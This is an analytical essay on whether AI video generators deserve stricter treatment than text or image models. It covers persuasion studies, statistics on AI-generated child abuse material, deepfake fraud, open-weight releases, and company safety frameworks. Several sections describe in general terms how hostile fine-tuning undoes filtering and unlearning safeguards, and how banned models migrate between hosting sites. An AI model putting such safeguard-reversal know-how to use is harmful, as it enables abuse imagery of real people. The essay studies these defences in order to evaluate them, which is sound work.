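Improvements in AI-generated video have not yet made it clearly more persuasive than text or still images. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on foreign policy in which people received an AI-generated video, a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, or a short text. The video changed policy preferences about as much as the long text and slightly less than the long text with images, although the researchers had expected it to have the strongest effect. All three changed preferences more than the short text did.

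The amount of detail in a message may therefore matter more than whether it is a video. A developer worried about persuasion would have as much reason to restrict a model that writes long, engaging arguments as one that makes videos. But the experiment presented a policy scenario rather than a fake recording of a real event, so it didn't test the case where seeing something happen matters most.

AI text can persuade people. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which policy messages shifted the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points. Telling people that AI had written a message made no difference to its effect, even though most of them believed the label. This is a problem for developers who rely on provenance marks, because a message may persuade people even when they recognise it as AI-generated.

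AI video can also persuade people, including of true claims. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) tested videos that corrected false beliefs about women's health. On a scale from −1 to +1, women's rejection of the false beliefs rose by 0.12 points when the presenter looked like someone from their community, and by 0.06 points with a neutral video. Compared with seeing no video, these were moderate to large effects of 0.80 and 0.52 standard deviations.

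The study reports no comparison with text, so it doesn't show that video works better. It does suggest that video has the advantage of letting a developer's customers cheaply match a presenter to an audience, and a fraudster or propagandist could do the same.

The Utah Valley study also left out text. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, deepfakes changed opinions as much as real videos did. That result is consistent with Wittenberg's, because fake and real videos can be equally persuasive while both are only slightly more persuasive than text.

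All these experiments are limited because the researchers decide what each person sees, whereas on social media people choose what to watch and share. Groh and colleagues cite research in which videos, especially of injustice, drew more engagement and stronger emotions than text with the same information. Suppose a false article and a false video each mislead 5% of the people who see them, but the article reaches 100,000 people and the video 400,000. The article misleads 5,000 people and the video 20,000, although an experiment would find them equally deceptive. Video could therefore do more political harm by reaching more people, but the experiments do not measure how often this happens.

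### Sexual abuse of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, published the most striking statistic about AI video. In IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels* (2026), the charity reported a 26,362% rise in realistic AI-generated abuse videos between 2024 and 2025. It had found 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025:

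(3,440 − 13) / 13 × 100 ≈ 26,362%

The percentage is so large mainly because analysts found only 13 videos in 2024. If they had found 26, the same 2025 total would have been a rise of about 13,131%. When the IWF later raised the 2025 count by three videos, to 3,443, the percentage increased to 26,385%. The absolute increase of more than 3,400 videos is a better guide to the scale of the problem.

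That increase is still serious. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that analysts assessed 63,682 criminal videos in 2025, so about 5% were AI-generated, up from almost none the year before.

The trend for still images was different. The table uses the IWF's published totals for 2025 and for the two years together. Its 2024 figures for still images and for all material are the difference between those totals.

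| AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34.4% |
| All | 7,007 | 8,029 | +14.6% |

The total grew much more slowly than the number of videos, and some offenders may simply have moved from making stills to making videos. The IWF says in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its analysts have seen this shift, although it does not record it. It also points to the spread of open video models and to changes in where its analysts search and what the public reports. The counts therefore measure what the IWF found, not how much material exists.

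Video did not replace still images for long. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 2025 figure is slightly lower than the 4,586 in the table. *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (InternetUA, 2026) notes that the new data cover only still images.

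AI videos also tend to show worse abuse. The IWF placed 65% of them in Category A, the gravest class in British law, which includes penetration and sadism, compared with 23% of AI stills in its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. But real videos are also in Category A more often than real stills, at 43% compared with 15%. For both video and stills, AI material was about one and a half times as likely as real material to be in Category A. The gap between AI videos and AI stills may therefore come mostly from what offenders use each medium to show.

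A still image can be enough to harm a child. According to InternetUA, the service through which British children report sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of apparently fake or altered images in the first half of 2026, up from 397 in all of 2025. In the United States, criminals have threatened to circulate a fake nude image of a child unless the child sends real ones. The sexualised pictures that Grok posted were also stills.

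American statistics are less informative about the medium. According to *Generative AI (GAI)*, from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the centre received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, a rise of about 1,326%. The starting point was again low, since the centre began tracking such reports only in 2023.

The figure for 2025 was 1.5 million reports, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI services and contained no information that anyone could act on. A later version of NCMEC's page leaves those out and gives a total of more than 400,000. Of these, about 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed AI abuse material, 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a prompt, and 145,000 concerned people using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file without a prompt.

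The remaining reports included 12,000 of abuse material in training data, 3,000 of other uses such as exploitative chat, and more than 200,000 with no explanation of how the person had used AI. The reports therefore cover text and datasets as well as pictures, and the published categories do not separate video from stills. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025. Companies had labelled only about 11,000 as AI-generated, so part of any rise may depend on who is checking.

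Text can also sexualise children, and the IWF has found companion sites that offer explicit conversations with simulated child characters. But still images and video can show a recognisable child to classmates or give a blackmailer a picture to circulate, which a written story does not do. The difference between text and pictures is therefore larger than the difference between stills and video.

### Fraud

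Fraud is harder to compare, because few figures show which medium criminals used. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes that criminals have used deepfakes to scam banks and to demand ransoms for relatives they pretended to have kidnapped, but it does not break down the losses by voice, video and text.

Individual cases show that both fake audio and fake video can deceive people. In 2019, the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a fraudster who had copied the voice of the parent company's chief executive, according to the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had suspected that the original written message was a scam, but stopped doubting it after the call.

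Criminals also steal large sums with text alone. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses in 2024 from business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier, or takes over a real account. That total covers thousands of complaints and includes messages written without AI, so comparing it with a single deepfake case can't show which medium is more dangerous.

The Arup case suggests that video is most useful to fraudsters for overcoming suspicion, particularly when a company treats a video call as proof of identity. A copied voice is enough for a telephone scam. A fraudster on a video call needs a system that responds immediately, as VASA-1 did, and many video generators are too slow. This kind of fraud is therefore a better reason to restrict live face animation and voice copying than to restrict every video generator. Slower models can still produce recorded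 material, such as a fake celebrity endorsement of an investment.

### Trust in real footage

Realistic fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them, because they give people a reason to doubt real recordings. Someone caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake, and the claim is more plausible because convincing fakes exist. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend.

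*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports several studies in which politicians gained support by falsely calling real scandals fake. However, the claim was less believable when there was video of the scandal than when people had only a written report.

Video was therefore still harder to dismiss than text in 2024, so it also had more credibility to lose. If people stop treating video as stronger evidence than a written account, journalists, courts and victims will lose a stronger form of evidence, a harm that fake text could not have caused. The studies came before most of the generators whose videos viewers now struggle to recognise as AI-generated, so they do not show how much of video's advantage remains.

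Some evidence suggests that deceptive videos increase doubt. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here* describes an experiment with a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. People who saw a deceptive version were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it than people who saw a version that revealed the trick, but they were much more likely to be unsure.

People in recent detection tests also mistook many real clips for fakes. Viewers called about 24% of real videos fake in the study by Shykula and colleagues, 28% in the one by Liang and colleagues, and 36% in *Synthetic Realities*. The figure in the older presidential tests was about 15%.

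This kind of suspicion is harmful when most videos are real. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 clips are fake, and viewers catch 52.6% of fakes but reject 24% of real videos. They would catch about five fakes and reject about 238 real clips. The example probably exaggerates everyday suspicion, because people look for signs of fakery when they are asked whether a video is fake. Still, advice to distrust everything could lead people to reject more real evidence than fakes.

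*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) includes comments from Sora users who had forgotten that everything on the app was AI-generated, and from others who doubted whether the accounts they met belonged to real people. The comments can't show how common such doubts are, or whether users carried them over to news footage.

The liar's dividend has also reached criminal cases. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine recordings of abuse are AI-generated and show no real child. The IWF gives no figures for how often offenders try this or succeed. Even an unsuccessful claim could force investigators to spend time proving that a recording is real.

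### Where video deserves stricter treatment

Loss of trust in real footage is the harm most clearly specific to video, though the evidence for it is still mostly indirect. Developers can reduce this harm with reliable provenance marks, but only if the marks survive editing and sharing.

In sexual abuse, pictures of any kind do more harm than text, and video adds movement, sound and longer scenes. A company that withholds its video generator for this reason but offers a poorly protected image editor is inconsistent, since stills are enough for blackmail and humiliation. Scammers can commit telephone fraud with just a copied voice.

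Political persuasion is the weakest reason for treating video differently. Text has been about as persuasive as video when the message is the same, including in the one recent trial that compared the two directly. A developer that releases a strong text model but withholds a video model for fear of propaganda would need to show that the videos would reach many more people, or that they would convince people of an event when a written account would not.

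## Whether safeguards survive open release, and whether one developer's restraint matters

Sexual abuse is one of the better reasons to be cautious about releasing video models. A developer might still publish the weights if its safeguards would last after release, or if people could already download an equally capable model. Much of the evidence on both points comes from image generators. Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, two and a half years before Alibaba published those of its video generator, Wan 2.1.

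### Stable Diffusion's release

Stability AI widened access to Stable Diffusion in steps that lasted only weeks. It tested the model as a hosted service and gave the code to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The first licence, preserved in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (2022), allowed only research use and forbade recipients to pass on the weights. The weights leaked anyway. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August and notes that people reportedly used the model to make sexual deepfakes of celebrities. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate", Mind Matters (2022) reported.

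The company went ahead with its public release on 22 August. As Willison explained in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), people could try the model free on a website or download it and run it on their own computers. The new licence allowed commercial use and made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally.

Stability AI also supplied a classifier that removed unwanted images from the output. The company told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that they could "readily" adjust the classifier's settings. The classifier was separate from the model, so users could also turn it off without affecting what the model could do.

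Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that Stability AI had red-teamed the model for intimate imagery. Its training data came from LAION-5B, which contained pornography, as did the LAION-400M collection that Google used. In December 2023 a researcher also found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. LAION, which made both collections, released a cleaned version of LAION-5B in August 2024, but many developers had already used the original.

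Most of the early misuse targeted celebrities. Within months, other people had built simpler tools and modified versions of the model, and users could make sexual images of private individuals from ordinary photographs. Kamachee and colleagues blame the growth of this abuse mainly on a few models with published weights, weak safeguards and pornography in their training data.

### Which open video models people use for sexual content

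Kamachee and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in video, in a study published in 2025 and revised in January 2026. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They found ten model families, each containing a developer's original models and the versions others had built from them.

They could not safely or legally search for non-consensual imagery, so they counted sexual content of all kinds. First, they searched for each model's name in six Reddit forums about AI pictures and video, three of them for sexual content. Second, they counted modified models on Civitai, a website for sharing such models, and on an archive of that site. Third, they counted the videos on Civitai itself.

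For each count, they calculated a model's share of the sexual results and its share of the other results, then divided the first by the second. Wan 2.x, the family that includes Wan 2.1 and 2.2, had 40.08% of the sexual results on Reddit and 15.79% of the others:

40.08 / 15.79 ≈ 2.54

A ratio above 1 means a model is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere. The table gives ratios for six of the ten families. A dash means the researchers gave no figure.

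| Model | Reddit search results | Modified models | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | – |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | – |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |

Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91% of the others, a ratio of only 1.04. It was the site's most popular open model for almost everything. These figures are good evidence that Wan dominated sexual video there, but weak evidence that people chose it especially for that purpose.

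Kamachee and colleagues list HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video among the models that people use disproportionately for sexual content. But each model has a ratio above 1 on only one of the three measures, and its average across all three is below 1. The evidence is stronger for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion.

Search results are also an imperfect measure of use, because people may post about a model they never ran or make abusive videos without posting anything. Some search terms, such as "Cosmos" and "mochi", are ordinary words that could match unrelated posts. The researchers had to assume that a model popular for sexual content in general is popular for non-consensual imagery.

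For comparison, they searched the same forums for Grok's video generator, a closed service that deliberately allows some sexual content. Its ratio was 0.58, compared with 1.39 for Wan. Wan's figure differs from the 2.54 in the table, apparently because this comparison used result counts rather than shares. They collected the data in November 2025. A month later, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress people, which the low ratio on Reddit had not predicted.

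### What developers say about their safeguards

Kamachee and colleagues also read the technical reports and licences for the ten families, looking for five kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Families with any mention | Longest account |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4 of 10 | Less than a paragraph |
| Removing abilities after training | 1 of 10 | A paragraph or more |
| Testing for sexual output | 1 of 10 | Less than a paragraph |
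| Staged release | 0 of 10 | – |
| Intimate imagery mentioned in the licence | 5 of 10 | A paragraph or more |

Licence terms were the most common safeguard, though they do little to stop private abuse. LTX-Video's developer mentioned none of the five safeguards. No developer reported testing what its model would produce after hostile fine-tuning, the most relevant test for a model with published weights.

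A developer may have used safeguards without describing them. The researchers also read only reports in English, although several of the companies are Chinese. They asked all ten developers for more information, but only CogVideoX's developer replied, saying briefly that it had done some filtering and testing.

Developers of open text models report only slightly more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) similarly surveyed ten widely downloaded language model families and six image and video families that people often use for deepfakes. Reports for six of the ten language families and two of the six others mentioned filtering data for safety. Only OpenAI reported hostile fine-tuning tests, for its open text model gpt-oss. None of the 16 reports mentioned staged release.

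The sample is small, and the researchers chose the image and video models for their links to deepfakes, so the comparison probably makes those developers look worse. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that companies release text models because they have found safeguards that last.

### What filtering the training data achieved

Stability AI tried a stronger safeguard with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. It used a classifier to score each training picture for sexual content on a scale from 0 to 1, and removed those that scored above 0.1. Stability AI described this threshold as conservative, meaning that it accepted the loss of many harmless pictures.

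Users protested. According to The Decoder, Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune the model to restore sexual content, and that no critic had given a good reason to publish a model trained on both sexual material and pictures of children. A model can combine things it has only seen separately, so he still wanted the filter even though he conceded that users could undo it.

Kamachee and colleagues use version 2 as their main evidence that filtering works. They searched Civitai for images using three words associated with explicit content and found at least 179,345 results for Stable Diffusion 1.x, compared with 128 for 2.x:

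179,345 / 128 ≈ 1,401

The true number for version 1 is probably higher, because the site showed at most 100,000 results per search. However, the comparison greatly overstates the filter's effect, because people used version 2 much less for everything.

The counts of modified models allow a fairer comparison. Civitai had 37,075 explicit models based on version 1 and 186 based on version 2, a 199-fold difference. For every ordinary model there were 0.49 explicit ones for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2. The approximate numbers of ordinary models were therefore

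37,075 / 0.49 ≈ 75,700 for version 1

186 / 0.20 = 930 for version 2

Version 1 had about 81 times as many ordinary models, so most of the 199-fold difference reflects its greater popularity. Version 1 also had about 2.5 times as many explicit models per ordinary model (0.49, compared with 0.20 for version 2). Explicit models made up about 33% of the total for version 1 and 17% for version 2.

Version 2 had other drawbacks that could explain its low popularity. Fortune (2022) reported that it was worse at depicting celebrities and imitating named artists. Mostaque attributed this to a change in how the model processed prompts rather than to filtering. The filter also removed many pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that users had to work harder to get good images of people, and the company loosened the filter for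 version 2.1 within weeks.

The factor of 2.5 could still underestimate the filter's effect. Some users said they abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual images. If they also stopped making ordinary images with it, the filter reduced both sides of the ratio. Civitai's figures cannot show how many people left for this reason and how many left because the model was worse at faces or artistic styles.

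The people who abandoned version 2 could also go back to version 1, which was still available, so version 2's low count of explicit images does not show that Stability AI reduced the total number of such images.

### Why filtering may protect text models better

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, are more pessimistic than Kamachee and colleagues. They studied a different filter, which removes all pictures of children from an image generator's training data, and tested it with a lawful substitute for abuse material. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would still leave millions in a collection of billions of images.

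They concluded that such filters give limited protection to hosted models and none to models with published weights. Fine-tuning defeated even perfect filtering, which they simulated with a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion's training. The model could not draw the character from any description they tried until it was fine-tuned. Filtering also had side effects. One filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in the original training data had children in them.

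The two groups disagree partly because they have different offenders in mind. Creţu and colleagues consider a determined criminal who will spend time and money to restore an ability. Kamachee and colleagues also consider the person who would give up if the downloaded model did not work at once, whom a filter can stop even if it fails against the determined criminal.

For text models, filtering has worked better against some dangers. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which developers removed documents about a whole scientific field, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and the models withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Filtering worked less well for general tendencies such as toxic language, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

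Knowledge of a dangerous technical subject is hard to restore with a little fine-tuning, perhaps because it involves many connected facts. Nudity is much simpler for a model to learn. If this explanation is right, developers of open text models may have a more durable safeguard against their models' most serious danger than developers of open video models have against sexual abuse. But the evidence for text is also incomplete, and a filtered text model could still answer dangerous questions when researchers gave it a document containing the answers.

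Video models have a similar weakness when users can upload photographs. A developer who filters sexual material out of the training data still cannot filter out the victim's likeness, because the user supplies it later.

### Removing an ability after training

A developer can also try to remove something from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning or concept erasure. To stop an image generator from imitating Van Gogh, for example, a company can train it further so that requests for his style produce something else, while checking that other requests still work. The change is in the weights, so users cannot switch it off like a separate filter, though they may be able to reverse it by fine-tuning.

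A released model's safeguards are often easy to reverse. Casper and colleagues report that hostile fine-tuning has undone many of them within dozens of training steps. Developers of new safeguards often claim that theirs are much more resistant, but in other researchers' tests the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Most of this evidence is about text models.

Concepts removed from a model can also return by accident. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) tested seven removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 and found that later fine-tuning on unrelated images sometimes restored the removed concepts.

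Some newer methods are designed to resist fine-tuning. The method in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) links the removed concept to related harmless ones, so that fine-tuning the model to restore the removed concept also makes it worse at generating the harmless ones. This slows the restoration and makes the resulting model less useful.

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training. One replaces the model's internal signals for the unwanted concept with random noise, leaving less for fine-tuning to recover. The other preserves the model's ability to make harmless pictures. In a test that used fine-tuning to restore Van Gogh's style to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an ordinary removal method had failed by step 100, while GIFT blocked the style completely until about step 600. After that, the model produced near copies of the training pictures but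 could not apply the style to new subjects.

GIFT also kept the model from producing explicit images through 2,500 steps. Kamachee and colleagues cite this as evidence that developers can build lasting safeguards, but GIFT's inventors ran the test themselves, used only a few dozen explicit images, and stopped at 2,500 steps. They removed one concept at a time and did not test a video model. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

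Removing concepts from video models is at an earlier stage. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested three methods on open video models, including a version of Wan 2.2. All three suppressed concepts without fully deleting them, so a concept could return in later frames. Removal can also reduce picture quality, which *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) says often happened with an earlier method that changes the model's weights.

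Current methods would therefore stop some casual misuse of an open video model, but a developer cannot rely on them to stop a skilled person from restoring the removed ability. Whether safeguards are adequate may also become a legal question. Kamachee and colleagues point to an Arkansas law of April 2025 that lets the state sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards".

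### The websites that share modified models

One skilled person can undo a safeguard for thousands of others by fine-tuning the model and sharing the result. However difficult the fine-tuning is, everyone else needs only to find the download, so the websites that host these modified models strongly influence how easy abuse is.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people's likenesses, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. 404 Media called this a major blow to the people making non-consensual sexual images. But users saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some stayed up for nearly five months, despite repeated removal requests and Hugging Face's rules against sexual content made without consent.

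Hosting companies can ban models even after their developers have lost control of the weights, and one ban can cover models from many developers. But banned files move to other sites, so a ban would work better if the main sites enforced it together and quickly.

### Whether withholding helps when an equal model is available

If a company withholds a video generator that is about as good as one people can already download, anyone who wants to abuse such a model can use the available one. The public loses the benefits of an open release and gains little safety. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2019 when it published a larger version of GPT-2.

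Older open models also affect how much one developer's restraint matters. Ding and Suresh (2025) note in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that open face-swapping models have been available since 2017 and that nearly 200 programs for making fake nude images depend on them.

Few studies measure how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models and older tools such as Photoshop. A report by the research company Graphika found that 34 providers of fake intimate images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023, and linked the growth of such services to open image generators. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out that Graphika did not compare open models with these alternatives. The report therefore documents a serious problem but does not establish how much smaller it would have been if Stability AI had kept its model weights private. Casper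 and colleagues also consider the added risk from open models unclear.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that one developer's restraint can prevent abuse even when a determined person has a way around it, rejecting what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Many of the people who make these images are teenagers, who may act on impulse, and some will not look for another tool if the easiest one blocks the request. They add that early releases influence what comes later, because users build tools and habits around the first model that works well. Developers kept using LAION-5B for years despite its contents.

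Their main evidence that friction helps comes from digital piracy. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although people could still find pirated copies if they tried. Other research found that users moved towards legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower.

These results support the claim that small obstacles change behaviour, but they are a poor guide to what one video developer can achieve alone. A large search engine can make many piracy sites harder to find at once. Withholding one model is more like closing a single piracy site, because the other models remain as easy to find as before. The results are a better guide to the effect of Civitai's ban. Piracy also differs because people who give it up can buy the film, and the research measured those sales. Someone who wants a sexual image of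 a classmate has no legal substitute, so they might give up or search harder.

Both sides could agree on a simple formula. Let *N* be the number of people who would abuse the new model, and *s* the share of them who would use an existing model instead if the developer withheld it. If the two models are equally harmful, withholding stops

*N* × (1 − *s*)

people. With 1,000 potential abusers, withholding would stop 50 if 95% of them switched, and 400 if 60% did. Supporters of open weights in effect assume that *s* is close to 1, while Kamachee and colleagues think that it is substantially lower. Neither side has measured it.

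The formula also shows that the argument from existing models is weakest when a new model is much better or easier to use than the alternatives. Withholding such a model prevents more harm because people who switch to the alternatives will do less damage. When MiniMax published H3 in July 2026, viewers rated it far above earlier open video models, so MiniMax could not fairly have argued that people already had an equally good model. A developer that published a similar model a few months later would have had a better case.

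Small increases can still add up. If ten new models each raised the amount of abuse by 5%, every developer could call its own contribution minor, but the total would rise by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). An agreement or law that covered all the developers could prevent much more abuse than one company's restraint.

### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could measure the value of filtering by training two otherwise identical video models, one with sexual material in its data and one without. Independent testers would then record how much time, money and skill it took to make the filtered model produce sexual material, using only lawful pictures of consenting adults. This would avoid the main problem with the Stable Diffusion comparison, in which the two versions differed in several ways.

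Kamachee and colleagues suggest that developers first offer a model as a hosted service, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers. The developer could then see how quickly people undo the model's safeguards before deciding whether to release the weights.

Measuring how many abusers switch models is harder. Researchers could compare abuse before and after Civitai's ban and Alibaba's decision to stop publishing its main Wan models. Police and charities would need to record which model made each image or video, and researchers would have to allow for other models released at about the same time. Watermarks could help identify the model, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes to an open model can make its watermarks undetectable. Interviews with offenders, including teenagers, could show whether they tried other tools when the first one failed.

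Withholding a model no better than those already available would protect few people if nearly everyone who wanted to misuse it switched to another. The hosting websites would then be a better place to act. If a third of those people gave up instead, withholding the model could spare many victims.

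## Why rules on catastrophic risk hold back text models more than video models

Several large AI companies have written safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a new model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards before releasing it. Most of the thresholds concern scientific knowledge, computer code or independent action, which text models are much better at than video generators. A video model can therefore stay below every threshold even if people can easily use it for sexual abuse.

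### OpenAI's assessment of Sora

When OpenAI launched Sora in December 2024, the company's risk framework tracked four kinds of risk: persuasion, cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in any category except persuasion. It reasoned that the other risks came from models that work with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, which were "currently beyond Sora's scope". OpenAI based this on Sora's purpose rather than on test results, but the argument is convincing for a tool that made clips of up to 20 seconds.

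Persuasion was the only risk category with a realistic chance of stopping the release of a video generator. OpenAI thought Sora might pose a persuasion risk because people could use it for impersonation, misinformation or tricking others into giving up money or information. The company limited depictions of public figures and added provenance marks, but gave Sora no persuasion score. A score could have affected the launch because, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, the company could at the time release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place.

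### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed that category four months later. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

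OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements for the persuasion category: the company's published rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures can restrict what people do with a model, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would delay a release.

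Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion. The next rating up would have put them over the old limit. The timing looks convenient, but it does not prove that OpenAI dropped the test to avoid failing it. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its research categories, which are risks it studies without setting release thresholds.

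In experiments, video has been only slightly more persuasive than text, so persuasion was a poor reason to treat video more strictly. But once OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, no remaining category fitted an ordinary video generator. OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025 without publishing an assessment of it under the framework. It relied instead on its content policies and its rules about real people's likenesses. It reported how often its filters worked but did not state a minimum success rate.

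OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, when it published a second framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists election interference and other influence operations as risks. It sets risk levels for cyberattacks and weapons but not for these operations, and says that monitoring after release may work better for them than testing beforehand. OpenAI had closed the Sora app a month earlier.

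### Thresholds at Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic

Of these companies' thresholds, the closest to the dangers of video is one in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) for models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and applies it to changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". That describes a chatbot better than a video generator, because most people who see a fake video have never used the model that made it.

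The company's manipulation test also focuses on people's contact with AI. In Google DeepMind (2026), researchers measure participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two groups whose AI is steered differently, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour. Researchers could adapt this design to video by showing people finished clips, but they would also need to estimate how widely the clips would spread.

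Google has checked its video generator Veo 3 for catastrophic risks. In 2025 it found little evidence that the model could replicate itself, use tools or help with cyberattacks, and only limited ability related to weapons and explosives. It also found that Veo 3 could make deepfakes, but worse ones than dedicated tools make.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) covered only content safety. The card links to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which assesses a language model for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, but it gives no such results for Omni Flash. The omission matters more than it would have for Veo 3, because Google says that Omni Flash combines Gemini's intelligence with Google's media generators. Google did withhold the riskiest feature, the ability to change what people say in a video, but without reporting that any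 threshold required it.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Adding a new kind of output to a released model can require a new risk report, but only if the change makes the model materially more capable in areas relevant to those risks. A text model that learned to generate video of real people would not necessarily need one. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the company's pre-launch assessment of a text model in the same three areas.

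Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for weapons and for faster AI research, but the company has no video generator to test. In May 2025 it released its language model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Google launched its video generator Veo 3 the same week. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) covered both launches and used Opus 4 to illustrate the danger of relying on voluntary governance. The same danger was evident a month earlier, when OpenAI rewrote its own rules to remove persuasion.

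| Company | Main areas with thresholds or risk levels | How they bear on a video generator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | No assessment published for Sora 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research | Brief results for Veo 3, none in Omni Flash's card |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | New outputs matter if they raise these risks |
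| Anthropic | Weapons, AI research | No video generator |

### Testing an image generator for biological risk

A model that makes pictures can still reach one of these thresholds, because a picture can contain writing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests of biological and cyber knowledge that the company adapted from ones designed for language models. OpenAI told the image generator to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, then graded the answer. Both versions of the model stayed below the thresholds, but OpenAI applied its biological safeguards as a precaution.

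A developer could test a video generator in the same way if its clips contained readable text. The test would detect dangerous knowledge, but it would not measure the risk of deepfakes.

OpenAI acknowledged that the new image model's greater realism could make political and sexual deepfakes more convincing. In a test, 1.09% of prompts designed to break OpenAI's rules led to an unsafe image that the main version's safeguards failed to block, compared with 1.64% for the previous model. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI did not name a failure rate that would have stopped the release, but it did check the model's biological and cyber risks against thresholds it had set in advance.

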